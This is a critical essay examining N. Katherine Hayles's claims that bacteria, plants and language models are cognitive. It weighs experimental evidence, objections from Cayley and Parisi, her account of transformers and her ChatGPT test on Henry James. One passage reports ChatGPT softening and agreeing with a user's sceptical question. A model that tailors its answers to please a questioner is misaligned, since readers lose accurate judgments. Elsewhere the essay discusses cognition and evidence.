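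Strictly speaking, the label is wrong, because Hayles denies both that everything is cognitive and that everything cognitive is conscious. In her conversation on Love & Philosophy, she limits consciousness to mammals and a few aquatic species. She says she would never call a tree conscious, but that it has "a form of awareness" of its surroundings, and she speaks of language models in similar terms. The phrase is unfortunate because many readers will take awareness to mean experience, whereas she explains it as taking in information and responding to it, without a self. Even if she did mean that trees have experience, she would still not be attributing it to rocks.

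A more careful critic could accept all this and ask what limits the account. Hayles needs an answer, because other writers have gladly drawn broader conclusions from the same findings. In the Stanford Humanities Center's *Sentient Plants, sentient bacteria*, Timothy Morton reports that slime moulds can navigate mazes and that bacteria exchange chemical signals, and calls this "great news for object-oriented ontology", a philosophy that gives humans no special rank among objects.

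In The Good Robot's *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (June 2025), Hayles cites an argument by Stuart Kauffman and Giuseppe Longo that scientists can map every possible path of a physical system, even a chaotic one, but not those of biological evolution. For example, if a little water gets into a fish's lung, the lung becomes a possible home for some worm or bacterium that nobody could have listed in advance. A chaotic system is hard to predict because we don't know its starting conditions exactly, but she says living things are unpredictable because of the "intentions and selections" they make.

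This argument can't support her boundary. Kauffman and Longo discuss how lineages enter new niches, and a lineage can be unpredictable while each bacterium in it follows a fixed routine. The appeal to intentions also assumes what a sceptic about bacteria denies. The argument creates a problem for her account of software too. In the same interview she calls software "overwhelmingly predictable", with neural networks as the exception, and according to the summary of unSILOed Podcast's *Bacteria to AI*, she treats deterministic mechanisms as noncognitive. Plain "if/else" programs, which she said in 2018 make meaning, would then no longer count as cognitive.

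Her remark about error gives her a better reason. A bacterium that swims into poison has gone wrong by the standard of its own survival, and a program that crashes has gone wrong by the standard of its design. No such standard applies to a glacier, an avalanche or a storm, however surprising its path. This is a principled distinction that excludes rocks but not thermostats. So if Hayles is on a slippery slope, it leads to treating simple devices as cognitive rather than to panpsychism.

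### Bacteria, peas and fungi

Hayles relies on experiments to show that simple organisms do more than react. The psychologist Maura Pilotti, who reviewed *Unthought* in 2017, complained that the book describes scientific findings so briefly that they lose their "power to compel". The 2025 essay gives more detail, but some of the studies support her claim less strongly than they first appear to.

Amir Mitchell, Yitzhak Pilpel and colleagues studied how *E. coli* responds to two sugars, lactose and maltose. In bacteria whose ancestors had been exposed to lactose and then maltose, lactose alone switched on the genes for using maltose, but maltose did not switch on the genes for using lactose. When the researchers kept supplying lactose without maltose, the bacteria stopped switching on the maltose genes in response, over generations. Hayles compares this with Pavlov's dogs, which learned to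 expect food at the sound of a bell and stopped expecting it when the food stopped coming.

But a dog learns within its own life, whereas natural selection produced this response. Hayles concedes that the response is genetic and "would still count as an adaptation", adding that the boundary between adaptation and learning may be less clear than biologists thought. This concession is a problem for her, because she introduced the five criteria to separate cognition from adaptation. Elsewhere in the essay she blurs the difference, writing that an organism's model of the world contains what it has learned "either as an individual or through evolutionary time as a species". If a species can learn by evolving, every adaptation is learned. The CRISPR defence that Bowden describes is a better case for bacterial learning, since the response depends on a virus that the bacterium has already encountered.

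Hayles draws on Monica Gagliano's research on plants. In one study, Gagliano's team repeatedly dropped potted *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves when disturbed. The drops did no harm, and the plants stopped folding their leaves. Folding reduces the light a plant captures, which matters most in dim light, and plants kept in dim light stopped folding sooner and went on ignoring the drops for longer. Some plants still ignored the drop after a month undisturbed. Leaves that were merely exhausted would have recovered by then, so the study is fair evidence of habituation, the simplest kind of learning.

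Gagliano's more ambitious pea experiment tested whether plants could learn to associate moving air with light. Her team grew seedlings for three days in Y-shaped mazes with lights and fans at the top, then ran the fans alone. The fans affected which arm the trained plants grew into, but did not affect the direction of untrained ones. Kasey Markel repeated the procedure in 2020 with a larger sample and a blinded analysis, and found no such effect. Gagliano and her colleagues answered that Markel had used different lighting, which did not attract the plants, so the fan did not signal anything they would grow toward.

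Hayles reports the failed replication and the reply to it in a note, without further discussion. The reply gives a reasonable basis for discounting Markel's result, but associative learning in peas remains doubtful without a successful replication. Plants could still meet Hayles's criteria through habituation, and through the anticipation that Paco Calvo describes in the Cornish mallow, which turns its leaves towards the coming sunrise and keeps doing so for a few days without sunlight.

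The evidence is thinnest for forests. Hayles credits the ecologist Suzanne Simard with discovering that fungi link the roots of trees, and quotes her claims that these networks carry messages, help trees favour their kin and resemble neural networks in layout. In 2023 Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema reviewed the field studies in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. They found too little evidence to conclude that such networks are widespread in forests, or that resources passing through them benefit seedlings. They found no peer-reviewed evidence that mature trees preferentially send resources and warnings to their own offspring. Hayles repeated the claim about kin two years after the review. The likeness to neural networks would prove little about cognition even if it held, since airline routes have a similar layout.

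Better experiments could settle what peas and trees do, but not whether to call it cognition. Pamela Lyon, who defends the idea of bacterial cognition, mocks opponents who resort to asking whether it isn't all "a matter of definition". Mind Matters' *Would Cognition in Bacteria “Dethrone” Humans?* (2021), a hostile opinion piece, is right on the narrow point that Lyon herself admits there is "no consensus definition" of cognition. Hayles is more relaxed about the definition than Lyon. She told Sampson that choosing a theory is like designing a speedboat, where the balance between speed and stability depends on what the boat is for.

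### The brainless frog

A definition chosen for its usefulness still has to sort cases consistently, and Hayles's own example of a noncognitive response can be used to test hers. When Pflüger cut off the leg that a brainless frog was using to wipe away acid, the frog switched to the other leg. Hayles calls this response inflexible. But by flexibility she means having more than one option, and the frog has two, since it uses one leg if it can and otherwise uses the other.

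Hayles does treat the early hatching of the tree-frog embryos as cognition. In both cases, however, an inherited mechanism produces one movement in normal conditions and another in an emergency, so it is hard to see why only the embryos should count as flexible. Pflüger drew nearly the opposite conclusion from hers. He argued that the spinal cord must have some consciousness of its own, which the philosopher Hermann Lotze disputed.

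Hayles can still exclude the frogs because they neither anticipated nor learned. But the experiment, as she describes it, gave them no opportunity to do either. To test whether they could, Pflüger would have had to give a signal, such as the touch of a brush, before each application of acid and watch whether the leg began to move before the acid was applied.

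## Is she precise about computation? Readings of programs and language models

*Taroko Gorge* (2009), by the poet and programmer Nick Montfort, is a short program that writes an endless nature poem. It holds lists of words such as "slopes", "crags", "dream" and "dwell", sorted by part of speech. To make a line, it fills the gaps in a template with random words from the right lists. Other writers have put in their own vocabulary, and Scott Rettberg's urban version, *Tokyo Garage*, produced "zombies contaminate the processor".

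In her 2018 essay on electronic literature, Hayles treats the computer as Montfort's co-author. She grants that the program does not understand what its words mean, but says that it "knows" its data structures, its rules of syntax, its randomiser and how fast the lines should scroll. She also credits the computer with beliefs (that the screen will respond to its commands), desires (to carry out the program's functions) and intentions. She points out that Montfort wrote the code but does not control which lines appear.

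She offers this as an answer to the philosopher John Searle. He imagined a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know, by looking up the characters in a rule book. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols isn't the same as understanding them. Hayles objects that the example reduces a sophisticated human mind to the level of the rule book, and she calls what *Taroko Gorge* knows "far more detailed and complex" than anything in that book. But the book would have to be far more complex than the program, because it must produce answers as good as a native speaker's, while Montfort's whole program fits on a few pages. The program "knows" its randomiser only in the sense that it runs it. By Hayles's own 2025 criteria it wouldn't be cognitive at all, since it takes in nothing from its surroundings and never learns.

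### Cayley's objection

John Cayley, who teaches literary arts at Brown University, writes programs of this kind himself. His *Literary Texts as Cognitive Codependents* (2026) goes through Hayles's examples one at a time. He has a stake in the matter, because Hayles discussed his *riverIsland* in the talk on which she based her essay, though in print she replaced it with *Evolution*, by Johannes Heldén and Håkan Jonson. Cayley reports that he had designed into *riverIsland* everything she said the computer knew.

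He says the same of *Taroko Gorge*. Montfort composed the templates and lists, other programmers built the randomiser, and the computer contributes a few random choices. Nothing a reader thinks or does changes the program, so Cayley sees no sign of the feedback that is supposed to hold a cognitive assemblage together. He proposes "codependency" instead, a play on "dependency", the programmer's word for software that other software needs to run. Author and reader depend on the machine to produce the text, which depends on them for its meaning.

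Cayley is right about these poems, and his case is even stronger for *Sea and Spar Between*, which Montfort wrote with Stephanie Strickland. It combines phrases from Herman Melville and Emily Dickinson into about 225 trillion stanzas, laid out on a grid like an ocean. A reader who enters the same coordinates twice gets the same stanza, so the computer doesn't even choose at random. Hayles herself quotes a comment in the code that only about 22 per cent of the code combines text and generates lines.

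Cayley goes further, arguing that people and computers can never form a cognitive assemblage. He takes his premise from Aden Evens's *The Digital and Its Discontents* (2024). Inside a computer, a word is a string of ones and zeros. It looks like a word only when the computer displays it for someone to read, so Evens calls it an icon, a sign that works by resemblance. Formal rules govern every operation on the string, and Cayley concludes that the digital has no contingency, meaning that nothing in it depends on circumstances that could have been different. People, by contrast, speak and write at particular moments in their lives. Cayley also rejects Hayles's claim that computers lend flexibility and adaptability to other technologies, because he thinks computers have neither.

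Hayles (2022), in *Inside the Mind of an AI*, had already argued that no real computer is perfectly abstract, because voltages drift, transistors overheat and cosmic rays flip bits. She calls such effects the "noise of materiality". This hardly weakens Cayley's argument, since he mentions cosmic rays himself and notes that engineers try to prevent such accidents. Hayles also confuses this physical noise with over-fitting, in which a neural network learns accidental patterns in its training data, and which would happen even on a flawless machine.

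A better reply for her would be that a program's output depends on its input as well as its rules, and the input can be as contingent as anything else in the world. It may be whatever people happened to post online or whatever a user happens to type. Cayley partly concedes this when he says that data can represent an author's circumstances. His contrast between icons and real words is also hard to assess, because he says the nature of real words "remains a mystery".

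Cayley's claim about feedback fails for chatbots. The model's answer affects what a person types next, and the growing transcript affects the model's next answer. Cayley objects that the model first breaks the prompt into tokens, which are often shorter than words, but tokenization only changes how the prompt is encoded. He also admires Kyle Booten's *Gyms* (2025), in which a program gives a human writer prompts and may take the responses as input. That is a feedback loop, and Cayley says the underlying relation is fundamentally the same in ordinary use of language models.

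### Are language models big Markov models?

*Evolution* imitates Heldén's poetry with a Markov model, a table that records which words followed each short run of words in his writing, and how often. Cayley admires how the work treats blank space on the page as a kind of word. He says that current language models relate input to output in "exactly the same" way, and that the main difference is that a Markov model has far fewer dimensions. Following Evens, he calls a language model a database in the form of a neural network.

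He is right in one formal sense. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, predicts the next token from at most the 2,048 tokens before it, and a big enough table could in principle do the same. But GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the table would need a row for every possible sequence of 2,048 of them, a number more than 9,600 digits long. With only 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, GPT-3 can't store such a table and has to treat similar contexts alike. This lets it continue a sentence that nobody has written before, which a plain table of counts can't do however long it gets.

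Cayley showed his sentence to the chatbot Claude, which replied that the sentence might understate what language models add to frequency statistics. He prints the reply in a note and says he is content with the sentence as it is.

### Parisi on reasoning

Luciana Parisi (2019), in *Critical Computation*, agrees with Hayles that machines now do much cognitive work without consciousness. But Parisi worries that emphasizing fast, nonconscious processing overlooks the reasoning that algorithms may perform, whereas Cayley thinks Hayles credits computers with too much.

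Parisi's argument depends on distinguishing three kinds of inference. Deduction draws out what the premises already contain, and early artificial intelligence relied on it. Induction generalises from many instances, as machine learning does when it finds patterns in data. Abduction, a term she takes from Charles Sanders Peirce, means inventing a hypothesis to explain something puzzling, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. Parisi places Hayles's nonconscious cognition with induction. She thinks this picture suits companies that profit from quick correlations and don't need reasons. She therefore argues that critics should ask what reasoning could become in machines, including whether learning algorithms already form hypotheses.

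Parisi gives little evidence that programs make hypotheses. She appeals to Gregory Chaitin's mathematical work on randomness, but Chaitin proved limits on what programs can compute and prove, which doesn't show that any program does this. She calls her own approach speculative.

Her objection still exposes a gap in Hayles's scheme. In the 2025 essay, Hayles counts proving theorems and writing poems as thinking, which she reserves for conscious beings. Later in the essay, she reports that Microsoft researchers found GPT-4 could construct mathematical proofs as well as a university mathematics student, and could write poems. By her definitions, either GPT-4 is conscious or some proofs don't require thinking. She accepts neither conclusion, and she has no term for reasoning without consciousness.

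### Hayles's case for language models

Hayles developed her five criteria for organisms and applies a modified version to language models. The models can't sense their physical surroundings, which are server farms, but she says they sense a "conceptual" environment made up of the representations they construct from billions of human texts. They interpret this environment through networks of correlations. They respond flexibly, since their answers vary even when someone repeats a prompt. They anticipate how people will react, and they learn, because otherwise they couldn't use language as they do. She concludes that they "should be regarded as cognitive systems".

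The change to the sensing criterion assumes what it should prove. An organism senses something outside itself, but Hayles defines the model's environment as representations that the model has made. Any program that reads its own stored data would meet that criterion. She could have avoided the problem by saying that a model receives a prompt from outside. Models that accept images and sound have an even stronger claim to sensing. But a spelling checker also receives input from outside, so the argument has to rest on the other criteria.

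Part of Hayles's evidence that language models are flexible is mistaken. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software usually picks among the likely ones at random. If the software always picks the most likely token, most of the variation disappears. A repeated prompt therefore gets different answers for much the same reason that *Taroko Gorge* produces different lines. Hayles also says that responses vary with context, which is much better evidence.

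For anticipation, she relies on signs that models have a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and feel. In the 2022 essay she reports a conversation that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google had with the company's LaMDA model. He described a girl who gives a classmate a dandelion and sees him squash it, and LaMDA's answer was that she might feel slighted. Agüera y Arcas chose this one conversation while making a case for the model. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman found that GPT-3.5 failed on slightly altered versions of standard tests. When a bag labelled "chocolate" was transparent and full of popcorn, the model still predicted that a person looking at it would expect chocolate. Both Ullman's results and the successes Hayles cites apply only to the models tested.

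Learning is the hardest of the five to judge. Training adjusts a model's parameters, but those parameters normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Hayles concedes that a trained model remembers only the text of the current session, and Cayley calls trained models "snapshots". If cognition requires continued learning, this is a serious problem for her account. But her essay mentions Jimmie G., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had lost the ability to form new memories, and nobody would say he had stopped being cognitive. So a system that learned in the past but no longer does may still qualify as cognitive.

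Models also do some learning during use. The 2020 GPT-3 paper by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the model could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. The effect lasts only while the examples stay in the model's input, but it fits Hayles's definition of learning as a change in behaviour after experience. It supports her account better than training does, because it happens in the system that people talk to.

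### Her account of the transformer

Neither Cayley nor Parisi checks Hayles's technical description of language models, but it differs in several places from the papers that introduced the technology. Current models derive from the transformer, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published in 2017 as "Attention Is All You Need". Its central operation, attention, lets a model use the other words in a passage when it processes each one:

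Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The model turns each token into three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value, using a separate set of learned parameters for each. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a score for how relevant the second is to the first. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, to keep them from getting too large. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that add to one, and the model uses these weights to average the values. In "the cat slept because it was tired", the word "it" might give "cat" a weight of 0.8, so the average for "it" would come mostly from the value for "cat".

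Hayles writes that the model adds together the products of queries and keys "to create a value", but the value is a separate quantity. For each token, the model takes a weighted average of values, and the queries and keys determine the weights. She also says that attention calculates the probability of a word, but attention weights are only the proportions in that average. The model computes the probabilities of possible next words at the end.

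Hayles says GPT-3 has 99 attention heads (units that each perform this operation), all running in parallel. Brown and colleagues list 96 layers with 96 heads each, or 9,216 heads in total. The heads within a layer run in parallel, but the layers run in sequence, each using the output of the one before.

Hayles makes a more serious error in the 2022 essay, where she says that backpropagation gives less significance to events further back in a chain and avoids going through the intermediate nodes. Backpropagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to a network's error by going back through every layer. The fading she describes is a fault that can occur during this process.

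Hayles's mistakes about the number of heads and about values don't affect whether a model is cognitive. A correct account would have helped her argument, because successive layers let a model build complex relations out of simple ones. Her treatment of probability matters more because she uses it against her opponents.

Those opponents are Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who in 2021 called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together word sequences without reference to meaning. Hayles answers that models also use correlation and inference, and that a system using "only next-word probability" could never write a proof or a sensible poem. But a language model does write by predicting one token after another. Any correlation or inference happens as it calculates the probabilities, so these are not alternatives to next-word prediction. She could argue instead that predicting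 the next line of a proof well may require some understanding of the proof.

Her other reply to Bender is stronger. Bender holds that meaning connects words to something outside language. Hayles replies that words also get meaning from other words, since dictionaries would otherwise be useless, and cites the computer scientist Christopher Manning's view that meaning comes in degrees. She accepts that learning from text alone gives models what she calls a "systemic fragility of reference". Her example is GPT-3's denial that it was conscious or could feel anything, followed by its claim that it was answering only "to defend my honor".

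### The Henry James test

In October 2024 Hayles questioned ChatGPT about Henry James's *The Figure in the Carpet* (1896). In the story, the novelist Hugh Vereker tells a young critic that one hidden idea runs through all his books. The critic's friend George Corvick claims to have found it, but he dies after telling only his wife. She dies too, and her second husband has never heard of it. Hayles chose the story because critics have never agreed on what it means. She also saw an analogy with the human sense of self, which runs through nearly everything people write but which a language model can learn about only from that writing.

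ChatGPT began badly, in one session giving the name Hugh Vereker to the young critic and saying that the novelist had no name. Hayles suggests that the paradox of calling a narrator "unnamed" had confused it about all the names, though she has no way to test this. When she asked why Corvick succeeded, it credited him with "a fresh perspective and an open mind", for which she finds little support in the text. When she asked whether the hidden figure could be a joke, she noticed that it softened her question, agreeing that the story might be "playful commentary" on literary criticism and giving three reasons.

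Hayles was most impressed by ChatGPT's answer when she asked what the story shows about the human sense of self. ChatGPT replied that the narrator seeks an identity through the secret, that his preoccupations lead him to false assumptions, that other people's opinions change how he sees himself, and that his failure hurts his self-esteem. She would have given a student an A for this answer. She says it shows "beyond doubt" how extensively language models have modelled human motives.

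The answer is competent, but the test can't show where it came from. There is plenty of criticism of the story online, and remarks about identity and self-esteem would suit many stories about ambitious young men. Hayles knew of this problem, and cites a finding that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten coding problems posted before 2021 and none of ten posted later, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier ones. An unpublished story would have been a fairer test, particularly if readers had graded the answers without knowing who wrote them.

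Hayles also reads ChatGPT's output generously. In a reply to her, ChatGPT wrote that its texts have no intended hidden meanings but that readers may still find depth in them, because language allows for ambiguity. Hayles says this comes close to the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, the idea that the language people speak shapes how they think, although the reply doesn't mention thought. She also says that none of ChatGPT's advice to readers of James was an obvious prediction, although the advice included "Read Carefully" and "Embrace Ambiguity".

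It isn't certain which model she tested. She calls it ChatGPT 3.5, but OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT with GPT-4o mini that July. Newer models have since superseded both. Bowden, in her BSLS review, already found the discussion of GPT-3 in *Bacteria to AI* "slightly dated". Muddled names in an old model are weak evidence about current ones, and a new test would be easy to run.

### Awareness and the umwelt

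Hayles writes that language models have "a kind of awareness", so different from human experience that she prefers not to call it consciousness. The remark is harmless if she means only the sense in which she calls trees aware. But she adds that language models are "aware of themselves as cognitive entities", which is a much larger claim. In 2022 she had written that GPT-3 "has no self-awareness", and she doesn't explain why she changed her mind.

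Her evidence seems to be ChatGPT's replies to her. When it wrote that human writing reflects the "challenges of being human", she took this as a sign that it realised it wasn't human. It also listed limitations such as a lack of personal experience, but she admits that its programmers may have supplied stock answers of that kind. She is rightly cautious about LaMDA's statements to the Google engineer Blake Lemoine that it had feelings and feared being turned off, noting that they may only repeat human writing. The same caution should apply to a model's statements that it has no feelings.

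Hayles answers the charge that she treats machines like people mainly with Uexküll's idea of the umwelt, a being's own sensory world. She argues that we should work out a machine's umwelt from its design. GPT-3, for instance, connects "tree" with "bark", "leaves" and "roots" but has never encountered a tree. She also speaks of its "mind", though only as an aid to imagination.

Cayley thinks this hides the difference between people and computers. He asks how an inert process with "no determinate body" could exist in a world at all, let alone have an umwelt of its own. This is a strong objection to a literal reading, because Uexküll's animals sense and act to stay alive, and a language model has no life to maintain. It is a weaker objection to Hayles's more modest claim, because thinking about what a model has access to does help to predict its mistakes, such as misjudging the weight of a stack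 of coins. But the usefulness of this idea as an aid to imagination isn't evidence that the model is cognitive.

Cayley and Hayles have moved closer in their positions on language. Cayley denies that a language model's output is language in the full sense, and Hayles claims that these models do not speak natural language, according to the description of Disintegrator's *LONGUE DURÉE II Pt. 1 (w/ N. Katherine Hayles)* (2026).

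Hayles still expects language models to teach people something new about themselves. In Unsiloed Podcast's *Episode 649*, she says language models can see the human umwelt from the outside and tell us about it. In the 2025 essay, she compares this with how humans study other species. But biologists learn about hummingbirds by watching and measuring them, whereas the models she describes learned about humans from what humans had written. The models may find patterns that no single reader could, including biases the writers never noticed, but they find them in descriptions that humans wrote from within their own umwelt.
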